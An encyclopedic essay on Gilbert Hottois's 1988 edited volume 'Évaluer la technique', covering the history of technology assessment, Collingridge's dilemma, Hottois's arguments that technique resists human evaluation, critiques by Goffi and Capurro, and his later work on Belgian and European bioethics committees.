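# "Évaluer la technique" (1988), edited by Gilbert Hottois, and the ethics of technology assessment

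## The book, its authors and the 1987 Brussels conference

*Évaluer la technique: Aspects éthiques de la philosophie de la technique* ("Assessing technique: ethical aspects of the philosophy of technique") is a collection of ten conference papers in French on the moral problems raised by technical development and the chances of controlling it. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois edited the book, and Vrin published it in Paris in 1988 in the series "Pour demain" ("For tomorrow"). The repository of the Université Libre de Bruxelles lists Hottois (1988), *Evaluer la technique*, under bioethics, with a length of 175 pages. According to a short review by Petit (1991), *HOTTOIS, Gilbert, éd., Évaluer la technique*, the papers come from an international conference held in Brussels in September 1987, whose title became the book's subtitle.

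Hottois, who died in 2019, taught at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and wrote on language, technique and bioethics. Before the conference he had edited a first collection on the same two subjects, *Éthique et technique* (1983), and set out his own position in *Le signe et la technique* (1984). According to *French Perspectives*, Cérézuelle's encyclopedia entry on French thought about technology, Hottois held that technical change is autonomous and has no ethics of its own. If he was right, evaluating technique is first a problem for philosophers and only then a job for administrators. Hottois took this view in his other writings, and the other speakers in Brussels may not have shared it.

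### Technique, technoscience and technology assessment

The French word *technique*, in the singular with the article (*la technique*), means technical activity and its products taken as a whole. English speakers usually say "technology". Writers differ on how much the word covers, and the economist Friedrich von Gottl-Ottlilienfeld understood it broadly. *Regard sur la philosophie de la technique en Allemagne* (Poamé, 1994) lists the four kinds of technique he distinguished: those that work on nature, with machines and materials; on an individual's mind and body; on relations between people, as in administration and schooling; and on intellectual problems, as in methods of calculation.

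*Technoscience* is Hottois's word for modern science and technique as a single activity, which consists more in acting on things than in contemplating them. A particle physicist has to build an accelerator before observing anything, and a geneticist often learns what a gene does by altering it. Hottois claims to have coined the word in *Technoscience*, an essay on the history of the term. He used it with a hyphen in a chapter title of *Le signe et la technique* (1984, reissued in 2018), and in the year of the conference he published an English chapter called "Technoscience" in *Technology and responsibility*, edited by Durbin (1987). If research is already a way of intervening in things, moral questions about technology arise during the research itself. They cannot be left until others decide what to do with the knowledge, as they could on the older picture, in which scientists first find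 out how the world is.

*Technology assessment* is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform public decisions about it. French writers often call it *évaluation sociale des technologies*. Bouchard and Doray use the phrase in *L'évaluation sociale des technologies* (2001), and Escomel's *Sociologie des Techniques* (1995), a bibliography for sociologists, gives it as the equivalent of the English term. The plural *technologies* fits the practice of assessment offices, which study one technology at a time, such as a type of reactor, a drug or a data network. Hottois's title uses the singular *la technique*, which refers to technology as a whole, a subject no assessment office has ever taken up.

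### Technology assessment up to 1988

In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose analysts worked for legislators rather than the executive. The French Parliament followed in 1983 with an office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, whose members are deputies and senators. The European Parliament started an assessment unit in 1987, the year of the Brussels conference.

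A typical study in this tradition begins with a technology and its alternatives. The analysts estimate how each would affect health, the environment, employment or the law, and ask which groups would gain and which would lose. They then set out several courses of action and leave the choice to politicians. Each of these steps has critics, and philosophers in West Germany and North America were already asking in the early 1980s how far analysts can quantify harms and benefits, and whether the facts in a study can be separated from the analysts' values.

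The effects considered worth assessing also change over time. Nowotny opens *Technikbewertung*, a comparison of European practice, with a case from the steel industry. Austrian engineers had developed the LD process, in which steelmakers blow oxygen onto molten iron, and an American researcher later studied how the Japanese adopted it. The researcher suspected that looser environmental rules had given Austria's nationalised firms a competitive advantage, and added that thirty years later nobody could imagine such a thing, since every Western industrial country now judged new technology by its ecological effects as well. A careful assessor of the LD process in the 1950s could have left out ecological effects, which a later assessor would have ranked near the top.

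France gained a second body of this kind in 1983, when President François Mitterrand created a national ethics committee, the Comité Consultatif National d'Éthique. Cérézuelle describes it as a permanent committee of forty, with representatives of philosophical and religious schools of thought, public figures and members of research institutions. Its founders wanted it to bring out different points of view and did not ask it to be impartial. Cérézuelle considers it a weak critic of technology because, in his judgement, it mostly reflects what experts or the public already believe. The two French bodies of 1983 divided work that the Brussels conference treated together. The parliamentary office took effects and policy choices, and the committee, whose main concern was medicine and biology, took moral questions.

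In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the best-known difficulty for technology assessment, now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know which of its effects will prove harmful. By the time the harm is clear, firms have built factories around the technology and users have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

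Leaded petrol fits the pattern well. In the 1920s oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. The deaths of several factory workers soon showed that the compound was poisonous in large amounts, but nobody could yet show how breathing small amounts for years affected the public. By the 1970s researchers had good evidence that it harmed children, but refiners and car makers had spent half a century designing fuels and engines around lead. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

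Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could correct later, and to give something up for that flexibility, since better forecasting alone would not be enough. A group of researchers in the Netherlands drew a different lesson and proposed "constructive" technology assessment, which brings the assessment into the design of a technology while designers can still alter it. Escomel lists their report under 1987, next to a Dutch government publication of the same year whose title refers to a "revival" of technology assessment in five European countries and the United States. The speakers in Brussels were therefore taking up a subject that governments had recently returned to.

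Collingridge's dilemma concerns how much people know about a technology's effects and how hard the technology is to change. It presupposes that people would steer a technology if they learned of its effects in time, and that they would succeed if steering were easy enough. A philosopher who believes that technique has slipped out of human control denies that assumption, and so thinks that neither flexible choices nor earlier studies address the underlying problem.

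### A young discipline in French

Philosophers writing in French had little institutional support for work on such questions. Germany, the Netherlands and the United States had chairs, journals or learned societies for the philosophy of technology, but French universities had none in the 1980s. There was no French-language society until the early 1990s.

Cérézuelle offers two explanations, one intellectual and one institutional. The intellectual one is that French thinkers mostly took science and technology to be plain expressions of human reason, so anything objectionable about machines had to come from their owners. Emmanuel Mounier, the founder of the journal *Esprit*, argued in 1948 that critics of the machine were really attacking capitalism. Cérézuelle finds the same assumption, that there was "no problem of the machine as such", among both Marxists and existentialists. The institutional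 explanation is that professional philosophers passed through a few Parisian schools, which reproduced the debates they already had, and teachers steered students away from the debate about technology.

The writers who did take technique seriously tended to work at a distance from that world. Jacques Ellul, a historian of law in Bordeaux, argued that technology had become a system that grows according to its own needs and resists ethical or political values from outside. Gilbert Simondon studied how engines and lamps evolve towards greater internal unity, largely independently of what their makers want. Cérézuelle says that the academic world received both badly. He points out that France committed itself to nuclear power in 1974 without the kind of public or intellectual debate that took place in the United States and Britain. Cérézuelle was trying to help establish the field, and his history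 sounds aggrieved, but the lack of academic chairs and journals supports his account.

In a 1984 passage that Poamé quotes, Hottois called the discipline very young and unsure of its identity, and complained that people could not always tell it apart from the philosophy of science or political philosophy. In *Philosophy of Science, Philosophy of Technology*, Hottois (2004) traced part of the trouble to his own profession. He argued that most philosophers of science had come out of the philosophy of language, and so they treated science as a matter of theories and statements and overlooked the equipment.

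Poamé, writing in 1994, thought that Hottois's remark of 1984 no longer held, at least for Germany. German philosophers could trace their subject back to 1877, when Ernst Kapp published a book explaining tools as copies of human organs. Since the late 1960s a "new generation" had worked closely with the association of German engineers, and philosophers and engineers sometimes co-authored publications. French-language work was catching up on a smaller scale. In 1988, when Vrin published the Brussels papers, Jean-Yves Goffi wrote a pocket introduction to the philosophy of technique and a journal article on Hottois, *Gilbert Hottois, penseur de la technique* (Goffi, 1988).

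### The ten papers and Petit's review

Petit's review is a single paragraph in *Laval théologique et philosophique*, a Quebec journal of theology and philosophy, and it discusses the ten papers together. Neither the review nor the university's record names any contributor besides the editor, so the other authors and the paper titles remain unidentified, and Petit's verdict has not been checked against the papers.

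Petit found the papers very uneven in value and interest. He thought most of them discussed technique in generalities, and that their philosophical approach made it rather abstract. He nevertheless saw in them a sign that ethics was returning in force, and he credited them with some shared ideas. He writes that the contributors all insist, in their own ways, on the urgent need to ask what human undertakings and products are for. They also point out that technique is more than a way of producing things, and that it has reached a real autonomy, which withdraws it "en quelque manière" (in some way) from the human will. Petit draws from this the book's main result, which is that the ethical problem of technique no longer lies only in what individuals do, but also concerns the choices of whole societies, their collective goals, and the possibility of controlling either.

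These ideas are in tension. Asking what technique is for assumes that someone could give it a purpose, and speaking of social choices assumes that societies choose. If technique has really escaped the human will, both assumptions are doubtful, and moving the problem from the individual to the collective does not help, because the collective is equally powerless. Petit seems to have noticed this, since he qualifies technique's autonomy with "in some way" and finally identifies the problem as whether control is possible at all. His paragraph does not settle the question, and he does not report whether any of the ten speakers did.

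The German philosophers whom Poamé describes also moved from individuals to collectives in those years, but for a reason that did not depend on autonomy. Günter Ropohl argued that technical development had left the sphere of individuals and become a function of large systems in which people and machines work together. In a 1987 book, Ropohl and Hans Lenk added that the consequences of an action in such a system belong mostly to the system, so moral appeals to individuals are bound to fail. Leaded petrol illustrates this. A driver who filled the tank in 1960 did nothing that an ordinary conscience would object to, and no child would have been helped if that one driver had abstained. The harm came from millions of drivers together with the refiners, the car makers and the officials who set fuel standards.

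Yet these same philosophers rejected the thesis that technical progress develops autonomously. They held that people make technology within social arrangements that people can change. This matters for interpreting Petit's summary. If individual ethics fails because the systems are large and complicated, better institutions, such as an assessment office, are a sensible answer. But an assessment office may only be describing what will happen anyway if individual ethics fails because technical progress follows its own course.

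Autonomy was a contested idea by 1987. Durbin's collection of that year, which includes Hottois's chapter on technoscience, also has a chapter by Joseph Pitt called "The autonomy of technology". Sociologists were more hostile to the idea. Escomel sorts their work into four currents, and only the technical determinists treat technical change as independent of society. A second group holds that technique and society evolve side by side. Social constructivists hold that society shapes technique even after a product has spread. The fourth group, which includes Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, refuses to separate the two. If Petit reports the papers correctly, the Brussels speakers leaned towards a position that many people then studying actual innovations had given up.

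Petit's complaint about abstraction would also have found support in Germany. Ropohl argued for a "differentiated" criticism of technique, which would look for real failures in particular sectors instead of praising or condemning technique as a whole. Alois Huning thought that no general and abstract definition could capture what technique is. Ropohl proposed to study three things that an investigator can observe: useful artefacts, the human activities and equipment that produce them, and the activities in which people use them.

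The Brussels speakers had some reason to speak generally, because studies of single technologies would not show whether technique as a whole has a direction or whether anyone sets it. But general claims also need cases, if only so that readers can tell what would count against them, and Petit evidently found too few.

The volume does not seem to have become well known among professional scholars of technology assessment. In 1995 Escomel compiled a bibliography of about thirty years of English and French literature on the sociology of technique, with separate lists for philosophy and assessment. The assessment list includes Collingridge's book, and the philosophy list includes two books by Hottois, from 1984 and 1993, but *Évaluer la technique* is in neither. The omission is weak evidence, because Escomel took most entries from the bibliographies of a few earlier works and asked colleagues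 to fill the gaps.

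## Why Hottois thought technique resists evaluation

Hottois set out his argument in two books published in 1984. *Le signe et la technique* ("Sign and technique") is the more theoretical, and *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien* ("For an ethics in a technical universe") is short and deals with practical questions. The library record of the 1988 volume does not show whether Hottois repeated the argument in Brussels.

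Missa (2022) recounts in *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois* that the first book condensed a 1976 doctoral thesis, which drew on Hottois's reading of science fiction, especially Stanisław Lem and Arthur C. Clarke. Hottois's question in *Le signe et la technique* was what would become of human beings in a million years, while in the shorter book he asked what we are going to do with human beings.

### The human standard

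On the instrumental view, technique is a means to purposes that humans set. In the everyday version, a car is a means of transport, and a good car is one that transports people well. Hottois was more interested in a deeper version, which Goffi reconstructs in his 1988 article. In this version, technique removes, one by one, the obstacles that keep humanity from becoming what it essentially is. Goffi's main example is Marxism, in which technique drives history towards a state where everyone can live out a human nature that scarcity and oppression had held back.

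Capurro (1987), in *Technics, Ethics, and the Question of Phenomenology*, lists three assumptions that Hottois rejected. Modern philosophers had assumed that technique belongs to the human world and not to natural evolution, that it is an instrument, and that theory can grasp it. The argument about measurement bears mainly on the assumption that technique is an instrument, and it has four steps:

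1. To judge technique as a means, people need a human standard, that is, an idea of what human beings are and what is good for them.
2. A standard must not change under the influence of the thing it measures.
3. Technoscience can change human beings, including the features that philosophers have considered essential to them.
4. Human beings therefore cannot supply an independent standard for technoscience.

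Goffi quotes the central passage from *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*, where Hottois writes that if man is to provide the measure of technoscience, he must not "be affected by the very thing he measures". The same principle applies to ordinary measuring, since a tailor's tape that stretched with the cloth would give the same reading however far the cloth stretched.

In *Le signe et la technique*, Hottois listed kinds of intervention to show that technoscience changes human beings. They cover the life cycle from conception to death, how people learn, how they experience the outer world and themselves, the rebuilding of the body with machine parts, and the species as a whole. Goffi adds examples and separates those that already existed in the 1980s, such as sperm banks, test-tube babies and artificial sense organs, from those that were only possible, such as cloning and the control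 of ageing.

In a later article in *Le progrès*, Hottois (1990) argued that neuroscience, cognitive science and artificial intelligence were also making *logos* into something to manipulate. *Logos* is a Greek word for both speech and reason, the faculty philosophers had relied on most to set humans apart from other animals. If he was right, no part of the human being remains outside the reach of technoscience and able to judge it.

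Goffi best illustrates what a change in the standard would mean. He imagines a biochemical treatment that stops ageing for good. Much of Western philosophy, from Plato's *Phaedo* to Heidegger's *Being and Time*, is about beings who know that they will die. Goffi thinks that people who had taken the treatment would find these books as impenetrable as a layman finds mineral formations. They could not use their lessons about a good life to decide whether the treatment had been a good idea. Missa finds the same thought in *Le signe et la technique*, where Hottois warns that unlimited technical action could lead to a world without moral experience. Our ethical categories belong to the human form of life, and Hottois doubted that they could be used to judge whatever came after it.

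### Speech and dopamine

Hottois distinguished symbolic action, which works through language and meaning, from operative action, which works directly on matter, bodies or brains. Goffi explains the difference by comparing psychoanalysis, an example he takes from Hottois, with a case from pharmacology.

A psychoanalyst treats a patient through talk rather than medicine, on the theory that the patient "suffers from language". The treatment succeeds if the patient regains a hold on the words and meanings that caused the trouble. Goffi's pharmacological example is phencyclidine, or PCP, an anaesthetic that became a common street drug in the United States. PCP can produce a state that doctors cannot distinguish from sudden-onset schizophrenia. Goffi cites a 1984 medical article which proposed that both conditions disturbed dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, and that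 the likeness might soon help to explain the disease. A doctor who understood the mechanism could then regulate the patient's dopamine, whatever the patient said or believed. (Researchers later traced PCP's main effect to a different chemical, glutamate, but the comparison works with either.) Goffi calls this kind of intervention inhuman, but also far more effective than symbolic treatment such as psychoanalysis.

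Goffi's example lets us work out what an evaluator could judge in each treatment, though he does not raise the question himself. In psychoanalysis, patient and analyst can discuss its aim as part of the treatment. The patient can reject an interpretation, and an evaluator can ask whether the analyst's account fits the patient's life or whether the analyst imposed it. It is harder to judge how well psychoanalysis works, because analyst and patient may disagree about what counts as a cure.

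The drug's effects are easier to judge than its aim. An evaluator can compare doses, count hallucinations and record side effects. But the chemistry of dopamine can't determine whether a good result is a patient who hears no voices, one who can hold a job, or one who gives the nurses no trouble, so someone has to supply that standard from outside. The patient is the obvious person to ask, but the drug has altered the brain the patient would use to answer.

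The evaluator still has other evidence. The patient may have stated a wish before the treatment or may look back on it after stopping the drug, and relatives can say what they noticed. Doctors also prescribe drugs in conversation, and patients usually consent to them, so symbolic action accompanies the operative one. The example shows that a drug can affect one important witness, the patient, but not that every standard fails.

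### A development without a goal

Hottois's second argument is that people could not use a fixed standard to guide technique even if they had one. He thought that technical development has no destination, so nobody can steer it towards an end chosen in advance.

Much of this comes from Ellul, who wrote the preface to *Le signe et la technique*. In *La technoscience*, a lecture written after 1999, Hottois quotes Ellul's 1954 book on the autonomy of technique. Ellul thought that technique causes political and economic change, and that older techniques combine automatically to produce new ones, with less and less active human participation. In 1990 Hottois still credited Ellul with a masterly demonstration that the technical world tends to grow by its own logic.

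Hottois set Ellul's idea in a much longer history by treating technical development as a continuation of biological evolution. He called this continuation "techno-evolution". In Goffi's account, new techniques appear as mutations do, whenever they are possible and without regard to purpose. Nobody at the end of the Pliocene, over two million years ago, could have predicted what some upright apes on the steppe would evolve into. Hottois thought we are equally unable to predict how technique will have changed us in a million years. Missa reports a more modest reason for the same conclusion, which is that future techniques will depend on scientific knowledge that does not yet exist. Collingridge's dilemma concerned the late discovery of one technology's harms, but Hottois was describing a sequence of technologies in which each makes possible others that nobody has imagined.

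Hottois saw a technical imperative at work in this process. Capurro gives it as "If something can be made, it should be made", and pairs it with a second principle, "Everything is possible". Hottois called the imperative *an-éthique*, meaning that it lies outside ethics. Goffi explains why this would be new. Older rules of thought and conduct, from Plato to Karl Popper, always ruled out certain events as impossible or forbade certain acts. Technique contains no principle that excludes anything. Goffi also notes that Hannah Arendt had used "everything is possible" to describe the basic belief of totalitarianism.

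The imperative covers two claims that Hottois did not always keep apart: a prediction that people will sooner or later do whatever is technically possible, and a command that they ought to. Engineers could obey the command most of the time without making the prediction true, and only the prediction can be tested against history. Either claim would make an assessment office pointless, because its reports are useful only if someone can decide against a technique.

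### Theory and manipulation

Goffi admired the book but objected to how it merged science with technique. Hottois claimed that even pure research is no longer disinterested theory. Its purity is mathematical, he argued, and mathematics is itself an operation on signs that have no intuitive content. On this view, scientists are already manipulating when they calculate.

Goffi calls this instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is a device for predicting experimental results and does not describe or explain anything. He gives several reasons to doubt it. A theory can explain much and predict rather little, as Darwin's theory of evolution does. Realists such as Popper and Mario Bunge, who hold that theories are about real things, had a serious alternative. And if physics were only mathematical formalism, nobody could write a popular book about it. Goffi concludes that if science differs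 from technique even in principle, the word "technoscience" is strictly speaking a mistake.

Goffi's Darwinian example creates a further difficulty, which he does not mention. Hottois relied on evolutionary theory to argue that humans are a passing phase in a process without a goal. That argument works only if the theory accurately describes the past. If theories only help people manipulate things, evolutionary theory gives no reason to think that humanity is temporary.

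A milder reading of Hottois avoids most of these problems. According to Guchet's *Les technosciences* (2011), Hottois meant the word "technoscience" to encourage the study of laboratory equipment and practices, which philosophers of science had neglected. Even Gaston Bachelard, who knew how much physicists depend on their instruments, had treated an instrument as a theory in material form. On this reading, Hottois denied that theory comes first but could still accept that theories also describe the world.

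Goffi's objection does little to weaken the argument about measurement, which requires only that technoscience can alter people. A dopamine drug works the same way whether the pharmacologist's theory is a description or a tool. But the objection does help the evaluator, who can use a theory that describes the drug's effects on the brain to find out how far the patient's judgement has changed.

### Language and technique

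Capurro, a philosopher who worked in Germany, accepted much of Hottois's criticism but thought it did not go far enough. He made two objections.

Capurro objected that Hottois separated language too sharply from technique. Hottois treated all human *logos* as centred on human beings and aimed at turning things into objects. Capurro, following Heidegger, thought another kind of speech lets things appear as they are. He added that language also changes through use, in ways nobody plans or foresees. If so, language shares a feature that Hottois considered a mark of technique, and the two are less foreign to each other than *Le signe et la technique* suggests.

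Hottois came to agree with much of this. In 1990 he wrote that sign and technique interact constantly, giving the example of the conquest of the moon, which powerful symbols had supported as much as technology had. In the lecture he went further and criticised Simondon for identifying culture with language while overlooking that language is itself material, invented and artificial, a criticism Capurro could have made of Hottois in 1987. When Vrin reissued *Le signe et la technique* in 2018, Hottois added a postface with a heading about abandoning an "essentialist and literary" style of philosophy.

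In the other objection, Capurro asked why Hottois wanted to preserve human beings and their ethical sensitivity. Nietzsche had suggested that man was something to overcome, and a philosopher who rejects human-centred thinking seems to have no grounds for disagreeing. By Capurro's account, Hottois admitted that the choice in favour of humanity has no ultimate foundation and comes from life more than from reason. This is consistent with the argument about measurement, since a standard that cannot be used to judge technoscience cannot be used to prove its own worth either. But it leaves Hottois with little argument against someone who would welcome a successor to the human species.

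### A standard that changes slowly

Neither critic questioned the step from "technoscience can change human beings" to "human beings cannot be the measure of technoscience". That step is weaker than it looks, because a standard can change a little and still be usable. From 1889 until 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris defined the kilogram. Over about a century, its mass and the average mass of its official copies drifted apart by some fifty millionths of a gram. Chemists and grocers went on weighing things without difficulty, and specialists detected the drift by comparing the cylinder with its copies.

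People who judge a technique are in a similar position. A technique rarely changes everyone at once, so those it has not changed can assess those it has. Most techniques also change only part of a person. In vitro fertilisation, one of the interventions in conception that worried Hottois, has led to millions of births since 1978 without changing what parents and doctors mean by a healthy or a happy child. The argument works only if a technique alters the capacities people use to judge it, and few items on Hottois's list clearly do so.

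People's standards also change without technique. Schooling, religion and law have altered them many times, and nobody concludes that this made evaluation impossible. Hottois's reply, in his 1990 article, was that cultural change takes place within a tradition, so later generations can still read and argue with earlier ones. He thought that technical changes to the species could produce breaks that no communication would bridge. Goffi's ageless readers of Plato are an imagined case of such a break. The techniques of the 1980s had produced nothing like it, since people with artificial joints or altered brain chemistry could still communicate with everyone else.

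The argument is stronger when small changes add up. One generation might accept, for good reasons, a drug that makes grief slightly milder. Their children would grieve less, see less value in grief, and accept a stronger drug, and so on until nobody mourned the dead. Each generation would have evaluated its own drug carefully, yet the first would have rejected the final result if someone had described it to them. An assessment office that studied one drug at a time would never have examined the whole change. Hottois's conclusion is therefore plausible for the million-year question in *Le signe et la technique*, but much less plausible for a parliament's decision about a medicine next year.

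### Techniques that people gave up

People have decided against many techniques that were possible. In 1958 American officials proposed digging a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosions. They had the bombs, but Iñupiat villagers and several biologists opposed the plan, and the government shelved it in 1962. In September 1987, the month of the Brussels conference, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut production of gases that were cheap and worked well in refrigerators and spray cans but were destroying the ozone layer.

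Other cases support Hottois. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly enlarged its weapons programme. A supporter could also say that someone may yet dig a harbour with nuclear bombs. In Goffi's version of the thesis, everything possible will happen "one day", and if one intervention proves impossible, a more radical one will take its place. No abandoned project could ever count against this version, but it also gives a government no reason to think that a ban will fail in the next fifty years.

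The comparison with mutation has a similar weakness. Mutations occur without a purpose, but natural selection removes many of the harmful ones. Laws, markets and public opposition filter inventions in a comparable way, and unlike natural selection, they can involve people acting with a purpose.

In his lecture, Hottois reviewed the main criticisms of the idea that technique is autonomous, or develops by itself. Philosophers influenced by the Frankfurt School, a group of German social critics, thought that people always want and plan technical development. They argued that belief in its autonomy benefits the minority who profit from it by excusing them from blame for the harm. Jürgen Habermas had called the thesis that technical progress is autonomous plainly false. In 1990 Hottois answered that Habermas seemed to think a technical remaking of humanity could not happen because it ought not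 to happen. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the possibility without examining it, but it does not show that technique is autonomous.

By then Hottois had largely given up the stronger claim. *Le signe et la technique* had a section on "blind autonomous growth", but in 1990 he wrote that there is no autonomous techno-evolution that uses humanity as its instrument, and that human beings remain the driving force. In the lecture he said that Ellul had pushed the idea of autonomy to the point of caricature. He kept the technical imperative but now attributed its power to people's matching desire to try everything, including what a humane person would find abominable. People can try to resist a desire, and Hottois ended the 1990 article by recommending prudence.

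## How Hottois thought technique could be steered

Hottois's argument that human beings cannot be the measure of technoscience seems to rule out an ethics of technique. In 1984 he answered that people should at least protect their ability to make moral judgements. He later looked for ways to make such judgements in practice, and took part in two ethics committees. This account comes from his other writings and from people who knew his work, not from the 1988 volume.

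### Power and prudence

In Goffi's account, the choice of 1984 is between power and prudence. Choosing power means carrying out every technical possibility, which eventually leads to the disappearance of human beings. People who choose prudence are guided by love and give up some possibilities so that human beings remain.

Hottois understood the attraction of power. He wrote of a "black transcendence", in which technique blindly generates a future beyond human understanding, and to which some people would gladly hand humanity over. Goffi thinks Hottois recognised how radical this attitude was but rejected it. He calls Hottois's own attitude resistance without illusions, and says it is not technophobia. Hottois objected to doing everything that technique makes possible, not to technique in general.

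Hottois proposed deciding which possibilities to give up by asking whether ethical sensitivity, the capacity to see and respond to moral questions, would survive them. This criterion did not require a particular morality. A Catholic and a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, could both accept it, since both moralities need people who care about right and wrong. The criterion also fits the argument about measurement, because if some techniques might alter the ethical sensitivity we use to judge them, we can at least try to avoid those techniques. Hottois had no metaphysical proof that ethical sensitivity should be protected, so protecting it was still a decision.

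The criterion is clear in extreme cases. It rules out a war that could kill everyone, and a treatment that would remove guilt and pity from a whole population, even if it left everyone healthier and calmer. The species would survive the treatment, but Hottois wanted to preserve more than biological survival. Goffi says that Hottois wanted an authentically human life to continue on earth, and that such a life is hard to define.

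Whether Hottois could allow the treatment against ageing that Goffi imagined depends on how ethical sensitivity is defined. Goffi suggests that Hottois may have meant by it a life that includes what the German philosopher Karl Jaspers called limit situations, such as death, suffering and guilt, which people cannot escape. On that reading, Hottois would probably have to reject the treatment, because it would change how people face death. If ethical sensitivity means only the capacity for moral response, he could allow it, because ageless people could still break promises, help strangers and feel ashamed.

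Most real decisions are far from this limit. The criterion does not help a parliament decide whether fertility clinics may freeze embryos, because people will go on having moral views about embryos whichever way it votes. The criterion is also hard to apply to small losses that add up. If a drug made each generation grieve a little less, nobody could say which dose crossed the limit.

### From resistance to negotiation

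Hottois took up such practical decisions partly because he was invited to. Missa recounts that Wivina Demeester, the Belgian state secretary for public health, was planning a national conference on bioethics for 1987. Only Belgium's Catholic universities had studied the subject in depth, and she wanted a secular philosopher as well, so she asked Hottois. In 1986 he founded a bioethics research centre with the biologist Charles Susanne, so he was already working in the field when the Brussels conference on technique met in September 1987.

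His publications followed the same path. Hottois (1989) wrote an English chapter for a volume on ethics and technology in the series *Research in Philosophy and Technology*, and his university's repository lists the chapter under bioethics. A year later he published the book *Le paradigme bioéthique* (Hottois, 1990), subtitled "an ethics for technoscience".

Boladeras's obituary *Gilbert Hottois* (2021) quotes the book's definition of bioethics. Bioethics covers questions of value that arise from technoscience's growing power over living things and that people can settle only by acts of choice. Hottois included medical ethics, the genetic engineering of plants and animals, the protection of species and the management of the biosphere. The phrase "acts of choice" recalls the decision he described in 1984, which also had no proof behind it. That decision was a single choice about the fate of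 humanity, whereas bioethics involves many smaller choices that people can later reconsider.

Hottois also kept working on the philosophy of technique. He helped found the Société pour la Philosophie de la Technique in Paris, and was its vice-president from 1990 and its president from 1997 to 1999. In 1993 he published a book on Simondon and technical culture. In *Généalogies philosophique, politique et imaginaire de la technoscience* (Hottois, 2014), he wrote that both bioethics and Simondon had enriched his idea of technoscience.

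Ellul wrote in 1987 that a technical culture was essentially impossible. In his lecture on technophobia and technophilia, Hottois explained why Simondon disagreed. Simondon thought that people feared technique because their education was mostly literary and out of date. They still pictured technique as a box of tools, although it had become a network that surrounded them. He wanted to bring technical knowledge into general culture, much as the *Encyclopédie* had done in the eighteenth century, so that culture could regulate technique again.

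Hottois thought Simondon had avoided the crude belief that every problem has a technical solution, but he found Simondon's proposal incomplete. Simondon expected techniques to change the physical environment, while culture would change people. He was writing before biotechnology raised the prospect of altering the body, the brain and the genome directly.

Hottois turned to H. Tristram Engelhardt, an American physician and philosopher, for that prospect. Engelhardt expected free people to remodel human nature in different ways, so that several species might eventually descend from ours. Hottois now wrote that such ideas open up the future and multiply hope. His conditions were that societies should reduce the suffering of all living things, preserve the diversity of species, cultures and techniques, and stop the strongest from dominating everyone else. In a 2002 dialogue that Missa quotes,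 he said that the real problem was to negotiate the changes so that they caused as little suffering as possible and gave people more chances to flourish.

In 1984, Hottois described the technical imperative as lying outside ethics. But in his essay on the word "technoscience", first published in 2006, he argued that a plural subject, made up of many people, conducts technoscientific research, and that this subject needs a moral conscience, which it could in principle acquire.

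Hottois moved gradually from resisting technical change towards accompanying it. The statement that a philosopher should "accompany" technique symbolically is in Missa's words, and he applies it to the work that began in the mid-1980s. Missa also says that Hottois used bioethics to slow or channel the blind growth of technoscience, which is still a kind of resistance. In print, the change had begun by 1990, when Hottois gave up the strong claim that technique is autonomous but still recommended prudence. It is plain in the lecture and in the dialogue of 2002, where he accepted that technoscience will change human beings.

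Hottois did not begin as an enemy of technique. Missa reports that Hottois's 1976 thesis concluded that the ultimate dignity of human beings lies in the daring and risk of negating their own nature, though Hottois added that he said this without exaltation.

### How the committees worked

A committee could serve as the conscience of a plural subject, and Hottois sat on two for years. According to Boladeras, he served on the European Commission's ethics advisory group (renamed after 1997) from 1994 to 2000 and on the Belgian bioethics committee from 1995. Missa dates his service on the Belgian committee from 1996 to 2010. Politicians agreed to create that committee in 1993, but it started work only in 1996. A biographical note for the *Forum de la Responsabilité Scientifique* (2006) confirms both memberships. Hottois compared the two bodies in an article with the same title as his 1990 book,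 *Le paradigme bioéthique* (Hottois, 2005).

The Belgian committee had about seventy members and deputies, all volunteers. Doctors formed the largest group, and there were about ten philosophers and theologians. The membership had to balance Catholics with non-believers, and the political left with the right, but members represented only themselves. Human rights were the one philosophical reference in the committee's founding text.

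A small group of members and outside experts drafted each opinion. The full committee discussed the draft, a special group revised it, and the full committee discussed it again. Instead of voting, the members approved a text that included each member's view and the arguments for it, and the committee could attach an anonymous note by a single member. Hottois called this a formal consensus, because the members agreed on the document without necessarily agreeing on an answer. Of the 32 opinions they adopted between 1997 and 2004, seven were unanimous or nearly so, and none of these concerned embryos or the end of life.

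The European group was much smaller, with nine members in the mid-1990s, according to *Ethical implications of biotechnology*, a notice from CORDIS, the Commission's research information service. Its members looked for a single answer that the Commission could act on. They had to agree on a rule but could accept it for different reasons. Hottois compared this with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which people of very different religions and philosophies had accepted. Only one of the twelve opinions he studied, on patents, contained an individual reservation.

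Both methods suit a philosopher who doubts that anyone has a fixed human standard, because the members can forbid or allow something without first agreeing on what a human being is, and can reopen the question when techniques or opinions change. Hottois favoured combining practical agreements like those of the European group with a full record of disagreement like the Belgian one. He thought that printing dissent helps legislators remember that passing a law doesn't settle a moral question. It also helps, in a small way, to preserve ethical sensitivity.

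He gave philosophers a modest part in this work. They had no higher standpoint than the doctors or lawyers, and the history of their own subject was full of disagreement. They could point out hidden assumptions and bad arguments, and play devil's advocate for defensible positions that the others ignored.

### The opinions on cloning

In February 1997 researchers in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from the cell of an adult animal. The Commission asked its advisers for an opinion. They held a round table in April and replied in May with the GAEIB's *Opinion on Ethical Aspects of Cloning Techniques* (1997). They accepted research on cloning animals, under conditions that protected animal welfare and genetic diversity. They recommended a ban on any attempt to clone a human being from the cell of an adult or child, and asked the European Community to condemn the practice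 in its coming legislation. CORDIS's *Biotechnology ethics advisors give opinion on cloning* lists their reasons as the high risks, the use of human beings as instruments, and the danger of eugenics. Hottois was one of the advisers at the time, according to Boladeras's dates, and he reports no reservation to this opinion.

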